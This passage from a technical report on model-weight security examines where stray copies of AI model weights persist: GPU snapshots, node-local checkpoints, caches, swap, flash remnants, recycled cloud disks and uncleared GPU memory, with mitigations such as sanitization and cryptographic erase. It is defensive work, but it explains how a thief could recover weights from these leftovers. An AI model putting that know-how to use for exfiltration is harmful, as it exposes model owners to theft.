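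A thief who is missing a shard could wait for a dump that contains it. In a serving cluster, that dump could come from any node running the same version of the model with the same split, because the weights don't change during serving. Otherwise, the thief could try to train replacement weights, which requires suitable data, many GPUs and people who know how to do it. Neither study indicates how much training this would take, so it is still unclear how valuable a partial copy would be to a well-resourced thief.

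The share of a model's weights that a copy contains can also be a misleading measure of the loss. Many companies adapt a public model with a method such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. A thief can download the public model, so only the additional weights are secret. They may be well under 1% of the total, and a small fragment of memory could contain all of them.

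### Snapshots made to be restarted

Recovering a model from a copy made for debugging requires forensic tools. Other software saves a running program so that it can restart later, and someone who obtains one of these snapshots has much less to work out because it already contains the weights, their descriptions and the code.

The main Linux tool for saving and restoring a running process is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), an open-source program that writes the process to files and restarts it from them. Its developers call the result a checkpoint, but it holds the whole running program, not just a model. CRIU alone cannot save GPU memory, so NVIDIA provides a utility called cuda-checkpoint. According to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU*, the utility blocks new GPU work, waits for current work to finish, copies the GPU memory into host memory and releases the GPU.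 CRIU then saves the process, including the weights now in host memory, to a directory that the user names.

This creates two copies, one in host memory and one on disk. The memory copy is needed only until the job resumes or CRIU has saved it, but the disk copy stays until someone deletes it. NVIDIA's worked example ends with the program running again and has no step for removing the directory. NVIDIA's suggested uses include periodic snapshots in case a job fails, which would produce new files each time, and moving jobs around a cluster, which would take the files to other nodes.

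The first version, in 2024, could not be used with many large models. It handled only one process, did not support memory shared between processes and could not restore a program on a different GPU. The current driver interface can restore a program on other GPUs of the same chip type if they have enough memory, according to NVIDIA's reference for it, *CUDA Checkpointing*. A thief would therefore not need the particular GPUs a snapshot came from, but would still need compatible drivers, and probably the program's files and libraries if these were not saved with it.

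The current interface can also bypass host memory. In that mode, the driver makes all of a process's GPU memory available to the program that requested the snapshot, which copies it to storage of its choice. The reference does not state what privileges the requesting program needs. An operator whose nodes run jobs for several teams should test this before assuming one team cannot save another's weights.

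*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) combines the steps, so that CRIU can save a container's CPU and GPU state in a single snapshot. Many earlier tools recorded every instruction a program sent to the GPU and replayed them all during a restore, which slowed the program and often meant rebuilding it from source. CRIUgpu has the GPU driver save and restore the GPU's state instead, so the program runs at full speed until someone takes a snapshot. The researchers tested it on training jobs for language models of up to 8 billion parameters and on systems with several GPUs. CRIU has included it since version 4.0.

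Better tools of this kind remove most of the inconvenience that used to discourage people from taking full GPU snapshots, but they also make it easier to take one without thinking about the weights. According to CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing*, the NVIDIA plugin automatically checks whether cuda-checkpoint and an NVIDIA GPU are present. On a node that has both, an administrator who uses CRIU only to move a container could end up with the model in the snapshot.

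### Snapshots at cloud providers

Serverless providers start a customer's program when a request arrives and stop it when demand falls. To start faster, some now restore a snapshot in which the model is already on the GPU. One of them, Modal (2025), announced an early version of this feature in July 2025 that saves the entire GPU state. Modal confirms in its documentation that these snapshots include the model weights. It stores them in the same distributed filesystem as customers' container images and storage volumes.

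Modal's *Memory Snapshots* recommends running the model on sample data before the snapshot to reduce start-up work later. The snapshot therefore contains a copy of a model that has already been shown to work. According to Modal's *Memory Snapshot (beta)*, an earlier guide to snapshots in general, the company keeps several for each deployed function because its machines differ, and it automatically expires and replaces them. If it treats GPU snapshots the same way, one deployment could produce several full copies of a model. A customer who deletes the original weights file should therefore check what happens to the snapshots.

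| Method | Where the GPU memory goes | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| cuda-checkpoint alone | Host memory | At least until the job resumes or ends |
| cuda-checkpoint with CRIU, including CRIUgpu | Host memory, then files in a chosen directory | Until someone deletes the files |
| NVIDIA's driver interface with custom storage | Wherever the requesting program copies it | As long as the operator of that program keeps it |
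| Modal's GPU snapshots | Modal's distributed filesystem | Until Modal expires the snapshot |

Other companies use the same components. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* describes a feature for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a cluster. The feature uses cuda-checkpoint to move GPU state into the program's host memory, where the snapshot captures it. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* documents an experimental feature that starts a serving program once, saves it and uses the snapshot for later starts. This feature relies on an agent that runs in privileged mode on the nodes. An intruder who took over the agent might be able to save the memory of any job on its node, so the agent needs as much protection as the official store.

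These snapshots can probably capture large models too. Doubleword's *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* mentions restoring a server for a 122-billion-parameter model in a few seconds with the same tools. This is the company's claim about its own work. The model is about 15 times as large as the biggest that Stoyanov and colleagues tested, and its weights alone would take up 244 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. A model spread over several nodes would need a snapshot of each node, all taken at the same point if the job is to resume.

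PyTorch also uses the term "memory snapshot" for a list of the blocks of GPU memory that a program has reserved, with their addresses, their sizes and the lines of code that requested them. Engineers use it to find out why a job ran out of memory. The list does not include the contents of the blocks, so it contains no weights and is usually safe to share with colleagues who are not allowed to see the model. But it should not be stored next to a GPU dump from the same process, because the addresses and sizes could help somebody divide the unlabelled numbers in the dump into tensors.

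## Staging files and swap on a node's local disk

A training job that fails every few hours loses less work if it saves checkpoints often, but sending several terabytes to central storage each time is slow. Many training systems therefore save most checkpoints on the nodes and copy only some to central storage. Supercomputer centres did this before AI companies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a library called SCR that writes checkpoints to each node's disk, flash or memory, adds redundancy in case a node fails, and copies a subset to shared storage.

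A local checkpoint becomes an incidental copy if it is still on the disk after the job has ended for good. It is easier to use than a GPU core dump because it normally includes the names and shapes of the layers.

### From the GPU to central storage

In a typical system, the part of the checkpoint that belongs to one GPU takes this route:

1. The training program copies the weights, and the other numbers it needs to resume, from GPU main memory into a buffer in host memory. If the program saves asynchronously, training continues while the remaining steps run in the background.
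2. The checkpointing software writes the buffer to the node's flash drive or to a RAM disk, which is a section of host memory that programs can use like a disk.
3. It sends a copy to at least one other node, called a peer.
4. At longer intervals, it sends a copy to central storage.

Three current products follow this pattern with some differences. NVIDIA's *Local Checkpointing*, part of its Resiliency Extension library for training jobs, lets the user choose between flash drives and RAM disks and makes the copies on peers optional. Google Cloud's Multi-Tier Checkpointing uses a RAM disk. SageMaker HyperPod, Amazon's service for training clusters, gained a similar feature in September 2025. According to AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*, a background program on the cluster manages the memory that holds the checkpoints.

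| System | First copy | Copies on other nodes | Central storage | Documented clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Resiliency Extension | Flash drive or RAM disk | Optional | Up to the operator | Automatic for broken or outdated checkpoints |
| Google Cloud Multi-Tier Checkpointing | RAM disk | One or more peers | Google recommends intervals of 30 minutes or more | Automatic on the nodes, none in central storage |
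| SageMaker HyperPod | Host memory | Adjacent nodes | At an interval the developer sets | No stated time for clearing the memory |

An engineer can use these systems without seeing most of the copies. Google Cloud explains that, in its design, only the node's local volume is visible to the job, and the software makes the other copies automatically. The training code therefore specifies one directory, even though the same data ends up on several nodes.

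The central store's log is no better as a record. The sample code in AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* saves the model to node memory every 10 training steps and to Amazon's S3 storage every 50. With those settings, four out of five checkpoints exist only on the nodes and never appear in the S3 log.

For jobs that the scheduler may interrupt, NVIDIA recommends always saving to shared network storage rather than local disk, since the job may resume on a different node and lose whatever was on the first node's disk. NVIDIA recommends this for reliability, but it would also keep checkpoint files off the nodes' disks. The buffer in host memory would remain.

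### How much one node holds

A checkpoint is bigger than the model. Training programs that use the popular Adam method commonly save three 32-bit numbers for each parameter, the weight itself and two running averages that guide its next change. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.86 TB for the largest Llama 3 model, of which 1.62 TB is weights.

The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* is for a job on 32 nodes. If the largest Llama 3 model were split evenly across them, each node would save about 152 GB, including 51 GB of weights. For GPUs with one peer, Google recommends a RAM disk 6.6 times the size of the local checkpoint, which would be about 1 TB of host memory on every node. The node's own latest checkpoint would fill less than a sixth of that, leaving ample room for older versions and data from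 the peer.

Copies on peers increase the share of the model on each node. If *N* nodes each save a different part, and the system keeps *F* copies of every part on different nodes, then

$$\text{share of the model on one node} = \frac{F}{N}$$

Google's sample configuration gives each node two peers, so *F* is 3 and a node holds 9.4% of the model instead of 3.1%.

The copies also reduce the number of nodes a thief needs. NVIDIA's software divides the training processes, usually one per GPU, into groups whose members hold each other's parts. According to NVIDIA's reference, the default group size is two, and a setting called the replication jump determines how far apart the members are. On nodes with eight GPUs, a jump of 8 pairs each GPU with its counterpart on the next node. Both nodes in a pair then hold the same 16 parts, so a thief could get the whole model by taking one drive from each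 pair, or 16 of the 32 nodes' drives. The copies exist so that the operator can rebuild the model after losing nodes.

### What a killed job leaves behind

NVIDIA's *Usage guide* requires space for at least two checkpoint parts per training process, one "clean" and one "dirty", multiplied by the number of copies. These are presumably the last finished checkpoint and the one in progress. At the busiest moment, a job that saves asynchronously with one peer could therefore have seven full or partial copies of the weights from a single GPU:

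| Place | Copies | After someone kills the job |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | 1 | The driver releases the memory, and the old contents may remain until something clears them |
| Buffer in host memory | 1 | The operating system releases the memory, with the same uncertainty |
| File on the node | 2 | Both files remain, though one may be incomplete |
| File on the peer | 2 | Both files remain, though one may be incomplete |
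| Central storage | At least 1 | Remains, as intended |

Four files outside central storage thus survive the job. On a RAM disk they last until someone deletes them, removes the RAM disk or restarts the node. On a flash drive they also survive a restart.

Automatic clean-up may not remove these leftover files. NVIDIA's clean-up code runs inside the training program, so it stops when somebody kills that program. Even if it ran once more, it would leave the last good checkpoint in place, because it deletes only broken or outdated ones. The software is supposed to keep that checkpoint so that the job can resume, and it can't distinguish an interrupted job from an abandoned one.

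Google's clean-up program runs on every node independently of the job. It deletes old checkpoints as training proceeds, and when a job restarts, it clears stale files before the job continues. If the job never restarts, its last checkpoint may stay on the node until another job starts there or an administrator removes the configuration, which also removes the RAM disks.

HyperPod stores checkpoints in memory that its own background program manages, so they should remain after the training program is killed, as recovery requires. AWS lets the operator reserve between 20% and 100% of the cluster's memory for these checkpoints, but it doesn't state in its overview or set-up guides when the service clears a finished job's data. An operator could ask AWS, or delete and recreate the nodes after a sensitive job.

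Copies accumulate in central storage too. Google Cloud's software never deletes its backups there and leaves the customer to decide how long to keep them. A job that saves one every 30 minutes produces 48 a day. An optional set-up step gives the default account of the project's virtual machines read access to the backups, so any program running under that account could read all of them.

### Downloaded and offloaded weights

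A serving node doesn't always need a staging file. Google Cloud's *Accelerate model loading on GKE with Run:ai Model Streamer* describes a tool that can avoid one by streaming the weights from central storage. A company might adopt it purely for speed and also end up with one fewer incidental copy on each node.

Download tools usually keep the files they fetch. The standard library for Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, saves files in a cache under the user's home directory for reuse. When it downloads a new version of a model, it does not remove the old one. This also applies to private models that the user has permission to download, so a node that has served several versions of a company's model may hold complete copies of all of them. The cache has a predictable location, which makes it easier to find than most incidental copies.

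Some programs use the disk as an extension of memory while they run. DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, can keep weights and optimizer data on an NVMe drive, a fast flash drive attached directly to the server, and load each part as the GPU needs it. This technique, called offloading, lets engineers train a model that doesn't fit in memory, but it puts much or all of the training state on disk. The files are working data, so a backup policy or an inventory of checkpoints would probably not cover them. If the program ends unexpectedly, they may stay in the offload directory.

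### Swap and hibernation

With swap, the operating system decides what to write to disk. When Linux reclaims memory that programs haven't used recently, it can drop cached copies of files because the originals are on disk, but it has to write a program's private data to swap before reusing the space. Weights that a program has read into its own buffer can therefore end up in swap, while those in a mapped checkpoint file do not, as with Linux core dumps.

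The contents of a RAM disk can also end up in swap. With tmpfs, the usual type on Linux, the operating system can swap them out unless the administrator forbids it. Pieces of a checkpoint can therefore reach a drive even if an operator chose a RAM disk to prevent that.

A program can keep its memory out of swap by locking it, which tells Linux to keep those pages in RAM. CUDA programs often do this for a different reason. The GPU can copy data directly to and from host memory only if the operating system won't move it during the transfer, so programs reserve "pinned" buffers. A pinned buffer stays out of swap while it is pinned, but if a loader first reads the weights into ordinary memory and then copies them to the buffer, Linux can still swap out the first copy.

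Swap is less common in AI clusters than on personal computers. The Google and Amazon systems above both run on Kubernetes, whose node software by default does not start while swap is on. Administrators can change this, and clusters with other schedulers have their own rules. Where swap is necessary, Linux can encrypt it with a random key that it generates at every start and keeps only in memory. This makes the old contents unreadable after a restart, which does no harm because nobody needs to recover old swap data.

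When a computer hibernates, Linux writes the contents of its memory to disk, even locked pages, so that it can turn off the power. After the computer wakes up, Linux marks the disk space as free but doesn't erase it. NVIDIA's driver can also save GPU main memory during hibernation if an administrator enables this. Servers in a data centre have little reason to hibernate, so the risk is greater on a researcher's workstation or laptop with a downloaded model. The simplest protection on a node is to turn hibernation off.

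### Why deletion leaves data on flash

When a program deletes a file, the file system marks the space as free but leaves the contents in place. On a magnetic hard disk, a user can remove the contents by overwriting that space. This doesn't work reliably on solid-state drives (SSDs).

A flash drive can write a single page of data but can erase only a whole block of many pages, so it cannot overwrite a page without erasing the block. When a program overwrites a file, the drive writes the new data to another, empty page and updates an internal map so that the old address leads to the new page. The old page keeps its data until the drive needs space and erases the block, after moving out any pages still in use.

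Drives contain spare flash for this purpose, which the operating system can't address. A command called TRIM lets the operating system report which addresses it no longer needs, but it often does so with a delay. Many Linux systems send TRIM once a week. Even then the drive may postpone the actual erasure. A deleted checkpoint thus goes through three stages:

| Stage | Who could recover the data |
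|---|---|
| Deleted, but no TRIM yet | Anyone with full control of the node, using ordinary software |
| After TRIM, before the drive erases the block | Usually only someone who can read the flash chips or alter the drive's internal software |
| After the drive has erased the block | Practically nobody |

The second stage has no fixed length. A training node that writes a 152 GB checkpoint to a 30 TB drive every ten minutes writes about 22 TB a day, so the drive has to reuse old blocks within days. When the job stops, these writes stop too, so the last checkpoints, which contain the most valuable version of the model, may survive longest.

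In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) filled drives with a recognisable pattern, tried to erase it, then took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly to measure how much data remained. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200. The drives had between 6% and 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. In one test, a drive held up to 16 old copies of the same small file.

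The researchers tried to erase individual files by ordinary deletion and by many overwriting methods, including several from government standards. They also deleted files and then overwrote the free space 100 times.

| Method | Data left on SSDs | Data left on USB drives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Seven-pass US Department of Defense standard | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
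| Overwriting with pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Secure deletion in Mac OS X | 67% | 9.8% |
| Overwriting the free space 100 times | 79–87% | 53–64% |

None of the methods for erasing single files was reliable. The results may even overstate how well the methods worked, because the researchers tested several on one drive, and a later method could have overwritten data that an earlier one had left.

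Overwriting the whole drive worked better. Two passes were enough for most of the eight drives the researchers could check, but one still had about 1 GB of old data, or 1% of the total, after 20 passes. They also tested a built-in erase command on seven drives whose contents they could read. It worked reliably on four. Two others erased everything only soon after a reset, and reported an error otherwise. The seventh reported success without erasing anything.

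These drives are now 15 years old and none was a modern data-centre model, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current NVMe drive. The mechanism is the same, however, because drives still can't overwrite a flash page in place. Drives have also grown, and a 30 TB drive with the same proportion of spare flash would have 1.8 to 7.5 TB of it, enough for at least two complete copies of the largest Llama 3 model at 2 bytes per parameter.

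Recovering weights would be harder than recovering a test pattern, which the researchers had designed to be easy to find and reassemble. Weights look much like random numbers, and a thief would have to put thousands or millions of pages in the right order. The drive's own records could help with this, because in the design that Wei and colleagues describe, the drive stores each page's address next to its data so that it can rebuild its map after a restart. Encryption is a much stronger obstacle, and many drives now encrypt everything they store.

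### Clear, purge and destroy

The main US guidance on erasing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), Revision 2 of Special Publication 800-88. NIST is the US government's standards agency. In the public draft that preceded it, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) describe three methods:

| Method | What it achieves | Is the drive usable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface | Yes |
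| Purge | Makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques | Possibly |
| Destroy | Has the same effect as purging | No |

Overwriting a flash drive with ordinary write commands counts only as clearing, because these commands can't reach the spare flash. Clearing may be enough if the drive stays in the same building and only another internal team will use it, but not if the drive held frontier weights and is about to leave the company. The draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, which is slow and adds very little protection. It warns against shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that a fragment could hold something useful.

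The final version from September 2025 no longer gives detailed techniques, except for cryptographic erase. For other techniques, NIST refers organisations to IEEE 2883, to National Security Agency specifications, or to another standard that the organisation has approved. The IEEE standard specifies which operations count as clearing, purging and destroying for each type of storage. In *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues (2026) note that the specification for NVMe drives refers to IEEE 2883 for purging, and they list what constitutes proof of sanitization as an open question. A companion standard for cloud and virtual storage was still in development in January 2026.

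NVMe drives have two commands that administrators can easily confuse. Format prepares a drive, or a section of it called a namespace, for new use. It erases user data only if the administrator selects that option; otherwise the data may remain in the flash. Sanitize is designed for erasure and covers the entire drive, including caches and spare flash. If a power failure interrupts it, it resumes afterward. A drive may offer up to three methods: erasing all blocks, overwriting them, or replacing the encryption key. Sanitize is the better choice when a node leaves service, if the drive supports it.

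Neither command helps much between two jobs if the drive also holds the operating system or another team's files. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that the dedicated erase commands usually work on the whole device. Erasing only part of it tends to rely on ordinary writes, which don't reach every place the data may have been. They prefer to sanitize the whole drive where possible but consider a partial method better than nothing. An operator could avoid the problem by keeping staging files on a dedicated drive, which could be sanitized without reinstalling the node.

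A failed drive needs separate treatment because it may no longer accept commands, and manufacturers often want it back under warranty. The draft considers a drive outside an organisation's control if the organisation exchanges it under warranty and won't get it back. If the node held valuable weights, it would be reasonable to give up the refund and destroy the drive.

### The cost of overwriting and the conditions for destroying a key

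Overwriting a large drive takes long enough to affect how a cluster runs. At 5 GB per second, overwriting 30 TB takes

$$\frac{30{,}000\ \text{GB}}{5\ \text{GB/s}} = 6{,}000\ \text{s} = 100\ \text{minutes}$$

If a node with eight GPUs does nothing else in that time, the operator loses more than 13 GPU-hours. For a cluster with 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used for Llama 3, the loss would be about 27,000 GPU-hours after every job. A second pass would double the loss, and the result would still only count as clearing. Operators are unlikely to accept this as routine.

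Cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second, regardless of the size of the drive. The drive encrypts all data as it writes it, and the operator erases the data by having the drive destroy the key. The encrypted data stays in the flash, including the spare areas, but nobody can read it.

It works only under certain conditions, most of which Chandramouli and Hibbard set out in the draft:

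- The encryption must have been on before the first sensitive data reached the drive. If an operator turned it on later, or doesn't know when it was turned on, unencrypted remnants may exist.
- Every copy of the key must be gone, including backups and copies that a third party keeps for emergencies.
- The place where the drive or the software stores the key must itself be erasable. This is harder with encryption software, which often keeps keys in the file system.
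- The encryption must be strong and the manufacturer must have implemented the command correctly.
- All of the sensitive data must have been in the encrypted area.

The condition about implementation is the hardest for a customer to check. Wei and colleagues found errors in manufacturers' ordinary erase commands, and so considered it "unduly optimistic" to trust them with the implementation. They also noted that taking an encrypted drive apart doesn't reveal whether the key is gone. They discuss a proposal called SAFE, which destroys the key and then erases every block, so that an inspector can at least verify the erasure. For a drive leaving the company, this combination seems worth the extra time.

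As drives have grown, the strength of their encryption has become a practical concern. Chandramouli and colleagues report that the 2025 revision of the standard behind most self-encrypting drives recommends using one key for at most 1 TiB of data and allows no more than 256 TiB. A 30 TB drive that followed the recommendation would need 28 keys, and a complete erasure would have to destroy all of them. But separate keys could also let an operator erase one section of a drive and keep the rest, which the draft describes as a form of partial sanitization.

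The operator could encrypt the staging area with a new key for each job, keep the key only in host memory and discard it when the job ends. If the whole node goes down, the key disappears when the memory loses power, so the protection doesn't depend on a clean-up program. If only the job fails, something still has to discard the key. The key could also leak into swap, a hibernation file or a dump of the operating system's memory, which would defeat the purpose. NIST's draft recommends combining software encryption with another method unless the organisation is confident that it controls every copy of the key.

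Encryption of this kind protects a drive that someone has removed or discarded, but it does not protect against an intruder on a running node, because the drive or the operating system decrypts the files for any program with permission to read them.

### Disks that pass between cloud customers

On rented servers, the cloud provider decides whether to erase a disk before giving it to the next customer. In an investigation published in 2012 as *Dirty Disks*, the British security company Context Information Security rented virtual servers from four providers and examined the raw contents of their disks. On servers from two providers, Rackspace and VPS.net, it found data from earlier customers, including fragments of databases.

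The following year, users of the cloud provider DigitalOcean discovered a similar problem. When a customer deleted a server through DigitalOcean's API, the company overwrote the disk only if the customer requested it. Otherwise, the next customer to receive the space could read the data left on it. DigitalOcean made overwriting the default after public criticism.

Neither case involved model weights, but a checkpoint on one of those disks would have been exposed in the same way. The providers had assigned the same disk addresses to new customers without clearing what was stored there, so anyone who read the seemingly empty space could find the old data without special equipment. DigitalOcean had a secure option, but customers had to know about it.

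Amazon now documents stronger protection for the local NVMe drives in its rented servers. The hardware encrypts all data with a key unique to the drive, and Amazon destroys the key when the customer stops or terminates the server. Because the encryption is always on and the customer never handles the key, this design avoids the most common causes of failed cryptographic erase. The customer has to trust Amazon's implementation, as with nearly everything on a rented server.

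The key survives a restart and the end of a job, though. A company that rents nodes for a year and runs hundreds of jobs on them may trigger this protection only once, when it returns the nodes. Until then, other jobs with the right permissions can read a forgotten checkpoint, and the company is responsible for erasing it.

Some shared clusters do clean up after each job. The University of Chicago's *Node-local Storage (local GRES)* warns users that the cluster wipes any files left on a node's local drive as soon as the job releases the drive. Each job gets its own directory, named with the user and job number, so the clean-up program can find the files whatever they contain. If wiping means ordinary deletion, remnants could stay in the flash for some time, but later users without administrator rights should not be able to read them. A company could adopt the same rule for its own nodes at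 almost no cost, as long as the clean-up program runs outside the job and still works after a crash.

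## GPU and host memory between one job and the next

Wiping a node's local drive after each job does not clear its memory. Three studies from 2013 to 2016 tested whether anything cleared GPU main memory before the next program could read it, and all three recovered data left by an earlier program.

### Experiments from 2013 to 2016

In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) tested two NVIDIA cards under Linux, a Tesla C2050 (a scientific-computing card) and a GeForce GT 640 (a consumer card). Their first program reserved four 64 KB blocks of GPU main memory, filled them with a known sequence of numbers and exited. A second program then reserved four blocks of the same size and, without writing to them, read back exactly the numbers the first had written. The second program used only standard CUDA functions and needed no administrator rights.

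The second program recovered all of the leftover data only if it reserved exactly as much memory as the first had released. If it reserved a different amount, it recovered only part of the data, presumably because the driver gave it a different region. This offers little protection. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya et al., 2018) reports that another team later recovered some or all of the leftover data by reserving the same amount or more.

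Di Pietro and colleagues also tested two other types of memory:

| Memory | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | Complete leak | The first program has ended and the second reserves the same amount |
| Workgroup local memory | Complete leak | The first program is still running |
| Registers, each thread's fastest storage | Partial leak of main memory, on the GT 640 only | None |

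The register leak was the most serious because it exposed main memory that another program was still using. If a program needs more registers than the chip has, the GPU keeps the excess in main memory. On the GT 640, the driver could assign it space that already belonged to another program. The amount of data leaked was proportional to the number of attempts, but the researchers could not change the other program's data. They thought a driver bug probably caused the leak.

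The main-memory leak exposes only what a program leaves when it finishes. For a job serving a model, that includes every weight on that GPU. The leak is harmless for some programs, such as encryption software whose final output is meant to be unreadable. Even so, in a test with public encryption software, the researchers found the original message or the key in 30% of attempts on the GT 640 and 12% on the Tesla.

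*Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, 2014) examined what clears GPU memory. One program wrote recognisable text to the GPU, and another searched for it after the researchers had switched users, done a restart or replaced the virtual machine. The results depended on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can detect and repair memory errors.

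| Event between writing and searching | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Another user starts a program | Data survived | Data survived if the driver stayed loaded |
| GPU reset | Data survived | Cleared |
| Restart without cutting the power | Data survived | Cleared |
| New virtual machine on the same GPU | Data survived | Cleared |
| Restart with the power cut | Cleared | Cleared |

With ECC on, the driver cleared the GPU's memory each time it loaded. Maurice and colleagues concluded that it did this to make ECC work properly and not for security, since it cleared nothing with ECC off. NVIDIA's persistence mode keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU, so that the next program starts faster. With that mode on, the driver did not reload between users, so one user's data stayed in memory for the next, even with ECC on.

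The virtual machine result is the most relevant to cloud computing. The researchers gave a virtual machine direct control of a GPU (called passthrough), then destroyed the virtual machine and started another on the same GPU. The second machine could read data from the first under both Xen and KVM, two widely used systems for running virtual machines.

The researchers also rented a GPU from Amazon but did not show a leak between customers there. Amazon had ECC on and persistence off by default, but a customer could turn ECC off to gain memory. Testing whether the next customer would then see old data would have required many rentals, with no guarantee of getting the same physical machine twice. Amazon told the researchers that it already dealt with the problem before allocating a new machine to a customer, but they had no details of the method and so could not verify it.

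*Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to AMD cards and to data whose layout the researchers didn't know. An image in GPU memory isn't labelled with its width or format, but neighbouring rows of a photograph look alike, so similar values recur once per row. The researchers could calculate the width from that repetition. They recovered all 29 of their test photographs after the program that loaded them had exited. They also recovered parts of web pages from Google Chrome, including account names and email subject lines.

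When an AMD card in passthrough moved from one virtual machine to another, the researchers recovered 25 of 29 photographs completely and two partly. They think the longer gap between the two programs gave other activity time to overwrite some of the memory. If a model's weights survived equally well, the next customer would get most, but perhaps not all, of what was on the GPU.

The method for finding an image's width would not work for weights, since the rows of a weight matrix do not look alike, but a thief who knows the architecture would already know each matrix's dimensions.

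### What NVIDIA's driver does now

NVIDIA has since published the source code of the part of its Linux driver that manages GPU memory. It still ships a closed version, but says that both versions have the same underlying source and that Blackwell and later chips run only on the open one. The published code is therefore good evidence of what the driver does on most current data-centre GPUs.

A comment in the code states that "Scrub on Free is enabled by default for GK110+". GK110 is a chip from NVIDIA's Kepler generation, so the rule applies to every data-centre GPU of the past decade. The part of the code that does the scrubbing, also published by NVIDIA, works roughly like this:

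1. When the driver takes back memory, it adds the pages to a list of scrubbing work. A page is a fixed-size section of memory.
2. The GPU's copy hardware, which normally moves data around, overwrites them.
3. The driver notes which pages are finished and returns them to the pool of memory that programs can use.
4. If there isn't enough clean memory for a new request, the driver can wait for more pages to finish.

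This is close to what researchers had proposed. Di Pietro and colleagues suggested clearing memory before the next program receives it. Maurice and colleagues preferred clearing it on release, because an intruder with full control of a machine can read GPU memory without requesting it from the driver. NVIDIA's method protects against this, except during the short time that pages spend on the list.

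NVIDIA's code includes a setting that disables scrubbing, so operators should check that it is not in use on nodes that handle valuable weights. Scrubbing can also fail to finish. When the driver shuts the scrubber down, it waits only a limited time for unfinished work. If that time runs out, the driver logs a fatal error, continues the shutdown and returns only the finished pages to the pool. It's not obvious what happens to the others. Operators could respond to that error by taking the node out of service and cutting its power.

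The comment about GK110 appears to contradict the earlier experiments. Maurice and colleagues apparently tested a Tesla K20, a Kepler card with a GK110 chip, and Zhou and colleagues tested an NVIDIA card from the newer Maxwell generation. Both cards leaked data. NVIDIA most likely introduced the scrubbing in a later version of the driver, since the copyright notice on the scrubbing code starts in 2016. Mittal and colleagues still wrote in 2018 that GPU drivers did not erase memory, but they were citing older studies. An operator checking whether a node scrubs its memory therefore has to consider the driver version as well as the GPU.

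Users have noticed the change. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a user asks why reserving memory is so slow just after releasing some. The thread attributes the delay to scrubbing, which the user had hoped a setting could turn off. In another thread, *What are the initialised values of numba.cuda.device_array()?*, someone reports that newly reserved GPU memory contained only zeros. The reply, given from recollection, is that the driver scrubs the memory so that nothing leaks between users.

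None of this is a guarantee. NVIDIA's documentation for the standard function that reserves GPU memory still warns that "The memory is not cleared", according to a quotation in the OpenCV forum thread *When i release the gpumat from bufferPoll,but data is still in memory*. Programmers therefore shouldn't rely on finding zeros, and a security team that counts on cleared memory is relying on driver behaviour that NVIDIA could change in an update.

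### AMD, shared GPUs and passthrough

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, uses an open-source driver that is part of Linux. When a ROCm program reserves GPU memory, the driver flags that memory as something that may contain sensitive data and must be wiped before release. The leaks that Zhou and colleagues found on AMD cards involved an older, closed driver, so they show little about ROCm.

Operators can also share a GPU between several jobs. In *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) compare NVIDIA's three ways of doing this. MPS, in which one program's fault makes the others fail too, isolates programs least, and Wang and Oswald consider it unsuitable for customers who don't trust each other. vGPU gives each virtual machine its own address space on the GPU. MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) divides the GPU into partitions with separate processors, caches and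 memory.

| Arrangement | What the driver code or design shows | Result in the three studies |
|---|---|---|
| One program after another, NVIDIA | The driver scrubs released memory by default | Leaks with older drivers |
| One program after another, AMD | The ROCm driver wipes memory on release | Leaks with AMD's older closed driver |
| MIG | The scrubber can work on each partition's memory separately | Not tested, since MIG is newer |
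| vGPU | The scrubber has separate code for vGPU | Not tested |
| Passthrough | The driver inside each virtual machine does the scrubbing | Leaks between virtual machines on NVIDIA and AMD cards |

Passthrough needs the most care because the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine. If the provider stops that machine while a job is running, the driver stops too and cannot scrub the weights. The next driver to load belongs to the next customer, from whom the weights need protecting. The ECC protection may have had the same weakness. If loading the driver cleared the memory, as Maurice and colleagues concluded, the second virtual machine's driver removed the first one's data, and a different driver might have left it there.

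Linux normally tries to reset a passthrough GPU when a virtual machine releases it, but in the 2014 tests a reset alone did not clear the memory. It would be safer for the provider to load its own driver between customers and use it to clear the GPU's memory.

Scrubbing a GPU at start-up doesn't necessarily solve this either. A patch proposed in 2026 for a new Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, *gpu: nova-core: load the scrubber ucode when vGPU support is enabled*, runs a scrubber during start-up because the GPU's firmware would otherwise hang. As with ECC in 2014, the purpose is to make the hardware work, so operators can't assume that the scrubber also runs each time the GPU passes from one customer to another.

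### Reuse inside one program

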